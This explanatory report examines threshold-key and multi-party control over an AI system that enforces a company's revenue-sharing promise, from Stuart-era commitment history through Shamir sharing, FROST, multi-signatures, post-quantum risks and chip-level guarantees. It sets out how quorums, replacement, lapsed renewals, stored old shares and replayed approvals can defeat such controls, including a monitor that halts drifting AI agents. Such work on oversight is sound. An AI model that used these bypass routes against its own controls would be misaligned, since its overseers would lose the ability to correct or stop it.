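# Threshold keys and multi-party control over AI enforcement systems

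## Why an AI enforcer's promise depends on who can change it

Under multi-party control, several people or institutions must agree before anyone can alter, replace or switch off an AI system that carries out a promise (the enforcer). The promisor is the company, state or group that made the promise and might later want to escape it. The beneficiaries are the people due to receive what was promised. The key holders are the people or bodies whose consent counts towards a decision, which they give with a cryptographic key or a vote.

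The promises mostly concern money. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect AI to speed up growth, though most of the gains may go to a narrow group of people and firms. They survey possible remedies, including a universal basic income, a universal stake in capital, and taxes on computing power, robots and wealth. A company or a government could promise any of these today, before the money exists. The beneficiaries would then wait, perhaps for years, while the promisor grows richer and depends on them less. If the promisor runs the enforcer alone, it can break its promise by editing the enforcer's software. The proposal is therefore to spread custody, meaning the practical power to alter, copy, run or stop the enforcer, among many parties.

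### The commitment problem

People often make promises to get something in return, such as a loan, a vote or a permit. Once they have it, the promise is mostly a burden. If they can still undo the promise, they now have a reason to, and that reason grows as the support they gained matters less. Those who foresee this will withhold their support or demand more for it, so being free to break a promise also hurts whoever makes it. Economists call this the commitment problem.

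The economist Daron Acemoglu applied this commitment problem to politics in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain at no cost and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient outcome, whoever held the rights at the start. Acemoglu argues that rulers and subjects often cannot bargain their way to good policy like this, with the subjects compensating the ruler for anything the ruler gives up, because nobody outside the state can hold it to a contract. A ruler who keeps power cannot bind its future use, and one who surrenders it for a pension has no way to stop the new rulers from ending the payments. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the idea in a laboratory in *The Political Coase Theorem* and found that players with more ways to commit reached better outcomes for the group, even when using them meant redistributing political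 power. Laboratory stakes are small, however, and people making promises outside the laboratory have more to gain from breaking them.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) gives an example with larger stakes, the Stuart kings' treatment of their creditors in England. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London at 10 percent for one year. When the year was up, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. He then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown unilaterally cut the rate to 8 percent. The lenders got their principal back in 1628. James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095, promising to sell only a fixed number, then sold more at lower prices. By 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

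North and Weingast give two reasons why the wish to borrow again may not be enough to make a ruler such as the English Crown keep its promises. A ruler in an expensive war may care more about surviving this year than about having good credit in ten years. A ruler who finds a new source of funds also has less need of the old one. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

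After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its loans and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s. These figures do not prove that the new limits on the Crown caused the change. England was at war with France for most of the first decade and would have wanted more money anyway, and lenders were still charging 14 percent in 1693. But the Crown ended up paying a lower rate on a much larger debt, so lenders probably came to see it as a safer borrower. North and Weingast conclude that the same rule works differently depending on whether the ruler can readily revise it.

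AI may make the problem harder than it was for James's creditors, because the Stuarts expected to need lenders again. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that governments now have an economic reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes, and that automation could remove it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, applies an older result from the theory of conflict, that a party growing stronger cannot convincingly promise to keep the present bargain because it will later be able to demand a better one. Mohseni's main subject is bargaining between humans and AI, but if AI remains a tool, the stronger party is whoever controls it. A promisor that becomes very rich may well keep a promise to pay a fixed sum, because the sum will be small relative to its wealth. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a fixed share of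 revenue, because the payment grows with the revenue.

### What an AI enforcer adds

A standard answer to the commitment problem is to visibly give up some of one's own options. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, classifies ways AI systems might do something similar with each other. They could open their internal workings to each other, or build a central arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them to check whether each intends to keep its agreements. They could also pass trust along a network, so that A believes C because both have reason to believe B. Repeated dealings and the threat of punishment also help.

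Two other mechanisms in Leskelä's taxonomy most resemble an AI enforcer. Automation replaces a later decision with a device that responds in a fixed way, like the Soviet nuclear control systems that sensors alone could presumably trigger. Strategic delegation means appointing an agent whose incentives differ from one's own. If a firm's manager is responsible only for keeping the firm in the market, not for its profit, rivals will expect the manager to fight off a new competitor even at a loss. A company that hands its payments to an AI system trained to make them is using a bit of both mechanisms.

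Leskelä is sceptical of each. An automated device does not remove the agent who set it up and who may have left a way out, and a delegate is only as convincing as the process that fixed its incentives. (Leskelä is also writing about commitments between AI systems, and leaves promises to humans largely aside.)

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most ambitious claim for AI as a commitment device. It suggests that people who disagree could jointly design an AI system that embodies their compromise and give it the means to enforce that compromise later. Human officials die, retire and change their minds, but an AI system's goals are information, which its operators can store in many places and preserve almost indefinitely with digital error correction. When a new kind of case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of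 the original system, explain the situation and ask for a ruling, or poll many copies with slightly different histories and take the majority view.

This picture depends on two conditions. First, someone must solve the problem of giving an AI system the intended goals, which Finnveden and colleagues think is achievable with enough time and effort but do not assume has been done. Second, the institution they imagine, which could last for millions of years, has uncontested military and economic dominance. A payments system in a company's data centre has nothing like that power. Forethought also describes a weaker case, an institution that is stable against everything except certain people's decisions. For an AI enforcer, those people are whoever can retrain or replace it.

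Other proposals face the same difficulty. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) treats restrictions built into an AI as commitment devices. Its example is OpenAI's Model Spec, whose platform-level rules neither developers nor users can override. OpenAI itself can override them because it writes them. In *program equilibrium*, an idea from game theory, agents commit themselves by showing each other their source code, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that this fails if someone can modify the code after the inspection.

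The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* examines nearly the same promise. States that lag in AI may fear that a leading state will withdraw its offer to share the benefits once its lead is wide enough. The paper proposes AI agents that refuse to act against a designated treaty, which could make such offers nearly irrevocable. It acknowledges that the parties would also need a way to verify that the agreed agents remain in use.

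### The example: six keys out of nine

Suppose an AI company promises the public a fixed share of its revenue. An AI enforcer reads the company's accounts, works out the amount due and instructs the bank to pay it. Nine key holders have custody of the enforcer, and six of them must consent to any change to it.

Somebody must be able to change the enforcer, because accounting rules change, "revenue" will need new definitions, and the enforcer may turn out to have a fault that sends money to the wrong people. If the company destroyed the keys and left the enforcer to run for ever, nobody could make these changes. Leskelä mentions the mistaken near-launches in the history of nuclear deterrence, some of them due to odd weather, as a warning about simple mechanisms that nobody can correct. But anyone who can correct the enforcer can also change it for bad reasons.

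The arrangement is a *k-of-n rule*, with k = 6 and n = 9. Any six holders form a quorum, a group large enough to authorise a decision. A blocking minority is a group large enough to prevent one. Its smallest size is n − k + 1, here 9 − 6 + 1 = 4, because if four holders refuse, the remaining five are one short of a quorum.

The smallest quorum is six of the nine holders, which leaves three out. Those three can be chosen in (9 × 8 × 7) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 84 ways, so there are 84 such quorums. Each holder belongs to 56 of them, and the other 28 can act without that holder, so nobody has a veto alone.

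The holders can lose three keys and still act, which is a large part of the appeal of a threshold over a rule of unanimity. Each loss does shift the balance, though:

| Keys lost | Smallest quorums left | Refusals needed to block a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 4 |
| 1 | 28 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | No change is possible |

These numbers don't depend on the cryptographic method used to split the keys, or on whether a holder consents out of conviction, under pressure or for a bribe.

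### Four ways to renege

The most obvious way to break the promise is to alter the enforcer. Someone could retrain it or edit its instructions so that it pays a smaller share or counts less of the company's income as revenue. This would resemble the Crown's cut from 10 to 8 percent. If the keys actually govern every change to the system, making such a change requires six key holders.

Replacing the enforcer leaves the original untouched and gives its job to another system. The Stuarts did this with judges, dismissing Chief Justice Coke in 1616/17 and Chief Justice Crew in 1627 for ruling against the Crown. They could also move disputes from the common law courts to courts they preferred. The Institute for Law & AI worries about a similar loophole, in which a state sends forbidden tasks to AI agents in a different government department. In the example, the company might tell its bank to take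 instructions from a new program. Requiring six signatures protects the old enforcer from tampering, but it doesn't prevent replacement unless the bank, too, will act only with the key holders' approval.

An AI enforcer's promise also depends on who can stop it. In 1672 Charles II partially repudiated a debt of more than £1 million in the "stop of the exchequer." There are more ways to stop an AI enforcer from paying, because someone could cut off its electricity, its chips, its access to the accounts or its authority to pay. Even a mathematically proved commitment depends on things outside the proof. In one example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on commitments that AI agents cannot break, the guarantee assumes that a payment service respects its own charge limits.

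The last way is to let a required renewal lapse, which takes no action from anyone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would let users bind themselves to a set of rules for a fixed term, without the power to revoke it early. To avoid gaps, the parties could agree to renew some time before each term ends, so that a party planning to renege would reveal this early by not renewing.

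A fixed term is a sensible precaution against permanent mistakes, but it lets the promisor escape enforcement with fewer allies. If the enforcer keeps running until six of the nine key holders vote to change it, the promisor needs six allies. If it runs only while six holders keep renewing it, the promisor needs four who refuse to sign, or just one if three keys have been lost.

### Removed or transferred

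On one of two rival accounts, the 6-of-9 rule removes the power to renege, for practical purposes, by sharing custody of the keys. North and Weingast similarly asked why Parliament, after constraining the king, did not start behaving like him. They say its motives were no better than his, but only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could authorise it, and independent courts constrained both. Parliament also represented wealth holders, who stood to lose from a default. Likewise, if nine key holders have different interests and some are close to the beneficiaries, there might never be six who want to break the promise in the same way. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) adds that decentralised cryptographic devices already coordinate software agents against adversaries with millions to billions of dollars at stake.

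On the other account, the power has only moved from the company to the key holders. Any six of them together can do whatever the company could have done alone, and people can fight over who the nine are. In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to the boroughs that elected members of Parliament, and only one of the 104 members those boroughs then elected belonged to the Whig opposition. The balance after 1688 did not last for ever. North and Weingast note that the checks on Parliament weakened as the Crown did in the later eighteenth century. Hadshar warns that power-seeking people in authority might be able to remove safeguards that become inconvenient to them, and a quorum of key holders could come to include such people. On this account, the public now relies on at least four of the nine holders, whoever they are at the time, always being willing to refuse, instead of relying on one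 company's good faith.

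## Splitting one key among many holders

The company in the example could try to enforce the 6-of-9 rule by keeping the enforcer's controls in a padlocked cabinet. For every group of five holders, the cabinet would need a lock that none of the five could open. Two groups could not share such a lock, because together they contain at least six people, and any six must be able to open everything. Nine people form 126 groups of five, so the cabinet would need 126 locks, and each holder would carry 56 keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with the same puzzle for eleven scientists, any six of whom can open the cabinet. That version needs 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys.

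Shamir's method, secret sharing, uses arithmetic instead of locks. A cryptographic key is a large number, and the method divides it into shares so that any k of them recover the key and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it. Each holder keeps one share, which doesn't need to be longer than the key.

### A secret in five shares

Take a secret of 11, five holders, and a rule that any three can recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme, the dealer, picks a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of holders, here 17. All the arithmetic is then modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The dealer also picks two random numbers between 0 and 16, here 3 and 5, and writes down

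f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x²

The secret is f(0). Each holder's share is the value of f at that holder's own number:

| Holder | f(x) | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | 37 | 3 |
| 3 | 65 | 14 |
| 4 | 103 | 1 |
| 5 | 151 | 15 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by computing 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3). The x terms cancel because 3 − 6 + 3 = 0, and the x² terms cancel because 3 − 12 + 9 = 0. Only the constant term, which is the secret, remains, multiplied by 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. With the actual shares, the sum is 3·2 − 3·3 + 14 = 11. Other groups of three use different multipliers. For holders 2, 4 and 5, the multipliers are 9, 12 and 14, and the sum is 9·3 + 12·1 + 14·15 = 249, which is also 11 modulo 17.

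Now suppose holders 1 and 2 try to recover the secret without a third. They know that it is 3·2 − 3·3 + y, or y − 3, where y is holder 3's share. If y is 3, the secret is 0. If y is 4, the secret is 1, and so on through all 17 values. Each possible secret matches exactly one value of y, and because the dealer chose the coefficients at random, no value is more likely than another. The two holders still know only that the secret is a number from 0 to 16, and a faster computer would not help them narrow it down.

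### What secret sharing lacks

The dealer knows the secret, so if the AI company is the dealer, it can hand out nine shares and still keep a copy of the whole key.

The holders also have to rebuild the secret to use it. Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share, and a signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Between uses the device holds nothing secret, so Shamir saw no need to protect it from inspection. But someone who tampers with the device before a signing can make it keep the key. Wang (2026), in *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths*, points out more generally that rebuilding a shared secret reveals it to whoever rebuilds it.

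The basic scheme also doesn't detect false shares. If holder 3 submits 15 instead of 14, the sum comes to 12 instead of 11. The other two holders can't tell that this is wrong, but holder 3 can subtract 1 and be the only one with the right key. Verifiable secret sharing fixes this by having the dealer publish extra values that anyone can use to check a share without learning it.

### A key that no dealer has seen

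Distributed key generation replaces the single dealer by having every holder contribute to the key. Each of the five holders picks a random number, splits it as above and sends one share to each of the others. Each then adds up the shares they received, including the one they kept from their own number. Adding polynomials gives another polynomial, so the totals are shares of the sum of the five random numbers. That sum is the key, and nobody ever computes it. If the numbers were 4, 9, 2, 16 and 14, the key would be 45 modulo 17, or 11.

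*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026), a preprint from the company EternaX Labs, uses this kind of set-up for the custody of digital assets and adds two safeguards. The holders check that all the shares are consistent, and each commits to a random number before seeing anything from the others, so nobody can influence the total by choosing last.

### Signing without assembling the key

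For the enforcer, the most useful thing to split is a signing key. Its private half signs messages, such as an order to install a new version of the enforcer, and anyone with the public half can check the signature. A threshold signature is one that k holders produce together without ever assembling the private key.

FROST is a well-documented way of doing this, specified by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, an informational document of the Internet Research Task Force (RFC 9591). It builds on the ordinary Schnorr signature, which works in a group of points where multiplying a fixed point B by a number is easy but undoing the multiplication is, as far as anyone has publicly shown, infeasible without a large quantum computer. The private key is a number s and the public key is the point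 s·B. To sign, the owner picks a fresh random number r, computes the point R = r·B, and hashes R, the public key and the message into a number c, called the challenge. The signature is R together with z = r + c·s. A checker confirms that z·B equals R plus c times the public key.

The formula for z contains only a multiplication by c and an addition, so the holders can each compute a piece of it from their own shares and add the pieces. FROST does this in two rounds, with a coordinator who passes messages and needs no secret:

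1. Each participating signer picks two fresh random numbers, d and e, keeps them, and sends the coordinator the points d·B and e·B.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of these points.
3. From the list, the message and the public key, each signer computes a *binding factor* ρ for every participant, then the joint point R and the challenge c. The signer replies with d + ρ·e + λ·(share)·c, where λ is the signer's multiplier from secret sharing (3, −3 or 1 for holders 1, 2 and 3).
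4. The coordinator adds the replies to get z and publishes R and z.

Suppose the challenge is 4, and the random parts d + ρ·e come to 5, 8 and 1 for holders 1, 2 and 3. Modulo 17, holder 1 replies 5 + 3·2·4 = 12, holder 2 replies 8 − 3·3·4 = 6, and holder 3 replies 1 + 14·4 = 6. The replies add up to 24, which is 7 modulo 17. A single signer with the key 11 and the random number 14 (5 + 8 + 1) would also have replied 7, since 14 + 4·11 = 58, but here no one computed the key.

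The binding factors tie each reply to one message and one set of signers, which blocks forgeries that worked against earlier threshold versions of Schnorr's signature. Each signer's random numbers hide its share, so the signer must delete them after use. If a signer reuses them, observers get more equations in the same unknowns, and with enough equations they can solve for the share.

Three of FROST's limits matter for custody. Connolly and colleagues leave key generation outside the specification and describe a trusted dealer in an appendix for completeness, so a company that says it "uses FROST" has not said whether anyone ever held the whole key. The protocol also needs every signer chosen for a run to finish it honestly, so one who refuses or sends an invalid reply stops that run. The coordinator can identify whoever sent an invalid reply and start again with someone else. Finally, FROST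 does not check what a message means, so the holders must find out for themselves whether the order they are asked to sign fixes an accounting fault or halves the payments.

### Replacing holders and refreshing shares

Over decades, some holders will retire and thieves may copy some of the shares. Shamir proposed changing the shares but keeping the secret, by moving to a new polynomial with the same constant term. In the example, the holders can add 4x + x² to the old polynomial. The added polynomial is zero at x = 0, so the secret stays at 11, but the shares change from 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15 to 7, 15, 1, 16 and 9. The first three still give 3·7 − 3·15 + 1 = −23, which is 11 modulo 17. A thief who stole the first two shares before the change (2 and 3) and the third after it (1) would compute 3·2 − 3·3 + 1 = −2, which is 15 modulo 17 instead of 11. The holders need no dealer, because they can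 generate the added polynomial jointly, as they did the key.

Resharing moves the secret to a different set of holders or a different threshold. Each member of a current quorum splits their share among the new group, and each new holder combines the pieces they receive using the usual multipliers. The public key stays the same, so the device that checks signatures needs no update and cannot detect the change. This is convenient when a holder retires, but it also lets any quorum transfer the key to nine people of its choosing without leaving a trace in the signatures.

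Former holders remain a danger because refreshing changes the shares but not the secret. Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 retire in different years, and the remaining holders refresh after each departure. An old share cannot be combined with the new ones. But if the three retirees kept their original shares of 2, 3 and 14, they can combine them to recover the key, which is still 11. Shamir noted that removing a holder works only if the share becomes inaccessible even to the person leaving. Wang likewise warns that destroying a custodian's part of a credential achieves nothing if somebody kept a copy.

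For the 6-of-9 key, this means at least four of the nine holders from each generation must delete their old shares, so that no more than five survive. Four holders are also enough to block a signature, but the holders who must delete their old shares may have left long ago, and nobody can prove to an outsider that they have deleted a share. The only complete fix is to create a new key and install its public half in every device that checks signatures.

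### Threshold signatures or multi-signatures

A multi-signature arrangement is a much simpler way to require six approvals. Each of the nine holders has a separate, ordinary key, and the device acts when it has valid signatures from six of them.

| | Multi-signature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see who signed? | Yes, each signature matches one holder's key | No, it looks like one signer's work |
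| Is the rule public? | Yes, if the device's settings are | No, the public key is the same under any rule |
| How do holders change? | Someone updates the list in every device | The holders reshare, and devices stay as they are |
| What must the device store? | Nine public keys, the number six and a way to update them | One public key |

Threshold signatures are simpler for the device, and they hide who signed, which may protect a holder from retaliation. This secrecy also protects six holders who break the promise together, unless the coordinator kept records or the designers added a way to trace signers.

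The hidden rule is a bigger problem for beneficiaries. Shamir pointed out that a company can give its president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. If signing requires three shares, the president can sign alone. From outside, a key split this way looks the same as one that needs three independent people, or one that a single person holds whole. The public would need evidence of how the holders made the key and who received which shares, so it would have to trust the key-making ceremony as well as the mathematics. A multi-signature device shows its rule directly, although nine listed keys may still belong to fewer than nine independent people.

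If six holders of a threshold key pool their shares, they can compute the key itself, and anyone who keeps a copy can then sign alone for as long as devices accept it. Under a multi-signature rule, six holders who approve a bad order approve only that order. The next one needs six signatures again, unless the first order changed the list of signers or the holders gave away their private keys.

Multi-signatures are vulnerable to gradual theft. Porechna points out that a leaked signing key stays dangerous until someone replaces it on the public list, so thefts can accumulate over the years, whereas holders of a shared secret can refresh their shares on a schedule. Porechna's design uses both methods. Each approving holder signs with an ordinary key and contributes a share towards a one-time code for that order, and the device requires both valid signatures and a valid code. A thief with six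 stolen signing keys but no shares can't produce the code, but the extra check doesn't stop six willing holders, who have both.

Multi-signatures seem the better default for an AI company's promise to the public. Changes to an enforcer should be rare, so storing nine keys and checking six signatures adds little overhead, and a visible rule is more useful to beneficiaries than a compact signature.

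### Keys that must last for decades

A promisor who can calculate the private key from the public one can sign without the holders, so the number of people they must persuade drops from six to zero. Shamir's scheme itself is safe from this, because fewer than k shares contain no information about the key, however powerful the computer. FROST, the signature scheme built on top of it, is vulnerable because most versions use elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer or a sufficiently good mathematical discovery could break.

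The second possibility became less remote on 2 December 2026. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, said in a joint statement with two other government agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA published guidance the same day telling operators of classified systems to find and remove several older methods. The NSA did not say in the guidance that anyone had broken these methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

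Outsiders disagree about what the wording implies. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that earlier NSA guidance already preferred the same larger alternatives, so the list would look the same with or without a new attack. The answer matters a great deal for FROST because four of the five versions that Connolly and colleagues specify, including the one they recommend, use curves of about 256 bits. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless recommend a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. Hurst's doubts seem reasonable, but putting a new elliptic-curve key into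 hardware that has to last until 2050 would still be a mistake.

The main replacement for current signature schemes is ML-DSA, a US standard based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, which raised concerns about ML-DSA too. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest version of ML-DSA. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack has an advantage only on structures vastly larger than those in the standards. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), remains confident in its post-quantum standards. The Review Group, however, expects the attack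 to improve, and it mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly.

Splitting a post-quantum key is harder than splitting an elliptic-curve key. An ML-DSA signer has to discard signing attempts that would leak information about the key, and several holders must make that check together without revealing the attempts to each other. Hash-based signatures rest on more conservative assumptions, but they lack the simple sums that FROST relies on. Porechna cites a proof that no threshold protocol for these signatures can treat the hash function as a black box, so the holders would have to compute the hash jointly, which is impractical.

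NIST is collecting designs for threshold schemes under final terms that Brandão and Peralta (2026) set out in January in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*. It received 60 preliminary write-ups over three rounds during the year, including FROST, at least three threshold versions of ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS), and schemes based on hashes and on systems of equations. One write-up, Kettle, builds on a candidate signature scheme called HAWK. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) recounts that by July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had recovered working keys for two HAWK-256 challenges in a few hours on one server. Teams must still submit full packages with specifications and open-source code, and NIST has yet to confirm the deadlines. Public analysis will then feed into a report, which Brandão and Peralta say may recommend further steps. A standard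 for threshold ML-DSA is therefore probably years away.

Multi-signatures avoid the wait, because each holder can sign with ordinary ML-DSA today. Each could also add a hash-based signature to every approval, and a forger would then have to break both schemes. All nine holders should switch, because if four still used a broken scheme, an attacker could forge their approvals and would need only two more.

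Encryption may also keep the shares confidential for only a limited time. The NSA warns that adversaries already store encrypted traffic, hoping to read it later. If the holders exchanged their shares over a connection protected only by elliptic-curve cryptography, someone who recorded it might eventually use a quantum computer to recover six shares from the same generation. Refreshing the shares later would not help, for the same reason that it does not stop former holders from combining their old shares. The first exchange of shares therefore needs post-quantum encryption or couriers.

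Finally, the device must be able to accept a new signature scheme. The NSA warns that equipment bought without quantum-resistant protection may need costly replacement, and a chip with a permanently etched public key is an extreme case. But whoever can install a new scheme can also change the list of key holders. If the manufacturer or the AI company has that power, it can remove the six-of-nine rule in the next security update. Changing the algorithm should therefore also require approval from six of the nine holders. They should make the change while the old scheme is still secure, because once it is broken, a forger can approve changes too.

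### What the security theorems promise

In Shamir's scheme, any k shares determine the secret, while k − 1 shares leave every possible secret equally likely, however much computing power an attacker has. In FROST, an attacker who controls fewer than k holders cannot forge the group's signature, provided that the underlying mathematical problem is hard, the hash function behaves like a random function, and the signers follow the rules about fresh random numbers.

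It takes k holders to sign an order, and any k of them can sign any order, though a blocking minority can still refuse to sign. A quorum's signature is equally valid whether the order improves the enforcer or destroys it, and whether or not the quorum should have formed.

The theorems also assume a limit on the number of corrupt holders. Connolly and colleagues write that threshold schemes generally assume an attacker who corrupts "strictly fewer than a threshold number" of signers. NIST asks for somewhat more. *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call* (Brandao, 2025) requires a proof of active security, which covers corrupt holders who depart from the protocol, and a technical argument for adaptive security, which covers an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt as the attack proceeds. Adaptive security better fits a company that wins over its key holders one at a time over many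 years, but it too assumes that at most k − 1 holders are corrupt. None of this depends on who the holders are, so a proof for a 6-of-9 key is equally valid for nine rival governments and for nine employees of the company that made the promise.

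## Connecting the keys to the model and the chips

A valid signature from six of the nine holders protects the promise only if some machine will not act without it. The simplest arrangement is a few lines of code on the company's own servers that check for the signature before changing the enforcer, but the company's administrators could delete those lines. Cheng (2025) makes the same point in *OML*, a set of slides on controlling AI models that other people run: whoever has a model can find and remove a permission check attached to it.

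To take the check out of the company's control, engineers have proposed building it into the chips, encrypting the model so that only protected hardware can decrypt it, running the model without decrypting it, or giving each holder only part of the model.

### Chips that accept only approved rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes adding a *guarantee processor* and a sealed enclosure to each AI chip, a combination known as flexHEG. The guarantee processor is a small auditable computer that sits between the chip and the outside world, monitors what passes between them and can block the chip from running. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys inside and can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules. In the example, six of the nine holders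 would control a rule that certain chips run only the approved version of the enforcer.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a short program for checking whether enough holders have approved a change. It takes in the new firmware (the guarantee processor's built-in software), the submitted signatures with their signers' names, a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k. It then works as follows:

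1. Compute a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware.
2. Start with an empty set of valid signers.
3. Take the next signature. If its signer is not on the authorised list, skip it.
4. If that signer is already in the set, skip it.
5. Look up the signer's public key and check the signature against the hash. If it is valid, add the signer to the set.
6. If the set now has k members, accept the update and stop. Otherwise, return to step 3.
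7. If the signatures run out first, reject the update.

Suppose the company submits seven signatures for an update that would halve the payments. Five come from holders 1 to 5, the sixth is a second signature from holder 5, and the seventh is from a retired holder no longer on the list. The program counts five signers and rejects the update.

The signatures that the program checks cover only the firmware, not a date or serial number. If the holders approved version 4 and later replaced it because it underpaid the beneficiaries, its old signatures would still pass. Petrie and Aarne therefore also want rollback protection, which makes a device reject any version older than the one it has on record. But nothing stops the quorum from changing the rule itself. An update can change the list of signers or the number k, so six holders could remove the other three or reduce k to one.

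Different changes could need different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. This would suit an enforcer that needs frequent small corrections. However, a new definition of "revenue" can move as much money as a new percentage, so the designers would have to judge a change's size by its effect on payments. They could also make some rules that nobody, including the quorum, could change. Petrie and Aarne warn that if such a rule had a security hole, nobody could repair it without the users' cooperation.

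An approved update has no effect until someone installs it, and a company that prefers the old rules may choose not to. Petrie and Aarne propose licences that expire. Each licence specifies the oldest firmware version allowed, and the guarantee processor blocks the chip if its firmware is older than that or if it has run too long without a new licence. With three-month licences, an operator could ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce that delay but are more work for operators.

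For a promise to pay, it matters a great deal which chips need the licence. If only the enforcer's chips need one, the company gains from a lapse because its payments stop. If all of the company's chips need one, a lapse also stops the business that earns the revenue, so the company has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the holders. But four holders could then shut the company down by refusing to sign, and few companies would readily accept that risk.

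Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that the extra hardware should add no more than 1–2 percent to the cost of a data centre ordinarily, or 5 percent if regulations require it. The delay may be a bigger problem. They estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Adding the parts to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker might find them easier to detach. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, possibly a state, for years. A replacement enforcer could also run on chips that have no guarantee processor.

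### A test with three signers

In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) tested a similar counting rule on approvals for halted AI agents. In this design, a monitor halts an agent whose behaviour has drifted too far from its baseline for too long, and the agent cannot restart itself. Named people then sign a decision to resume, to refuse or to reset the baseline. They act only after a halt, so whoever sets the monitor's threshold decides when they are consulted.

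The test used three signers, called Alice, Bob and Carol, and ran 1,000 events in each of seven scenarios:

| Signatures submitted | Number required | Result in all 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| One valid | 1 | Accepted |
| Two valid | 2 | Accepted |
| Three valid | 3 | Accepted |
| One valid | 2 | Rejected |
| Two valid | 3 | Rejected |
| One valid, one forged | 2 | Rejected |
| One valid, submitted twice | 2 | Rejected |

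All 7,000 results were as expected. The software counts signatures correctly, although running such a predictable check 1,000 times shows little more than running it ten times. None of the scenarios includes two signers who agree to approve something they should refuse. The software would accept their signatures, and Fernandez acknowledges that someone with a valid key can sign a malicious decision, although the signature then proves who signed it. The test does not show whether Alice, Bob and Carol are independent of one another or all work for the same company.

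In an experiment more useful to a designer, Fernandez submitted one signed approval 1,000 times within the five minutes during which the system treats an approval as fresh. The system accepted it every time when it kept no record of used approvals, but only the first time when it kept one. An enforcer's holders would need the same safeguard. Otherwise, the company could reuse a single approval for a one-week suspension of payments whenever it liked.

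### Encrypted weights and attested hardware

The holders could instead control access to the enforcer's *model weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Someone encrypts the weights and splits the decryption key among the nine holders. The holders release their shares only to a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that runs code and holds secrets the machine's owner is not meant to read or change.

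*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that already releases a key in this way, although its key opens the data for AI queries and not the weights. Applied to the enforcer, the steps would be:

1. The protected environment starts up, and the hardware produces an *attestation*, a signed statement of which software it has loaded.
2. Each holder's server checks that the hardware is genuine and that the software is an authorised version.
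3. If both checks pass, the server sends its share over an encrypted connection.
4. Once six shares have arrived, the environment rebuilds the key in its memory, decrypts the weights and starts the enforcer. It erases the key when it has finished with it.

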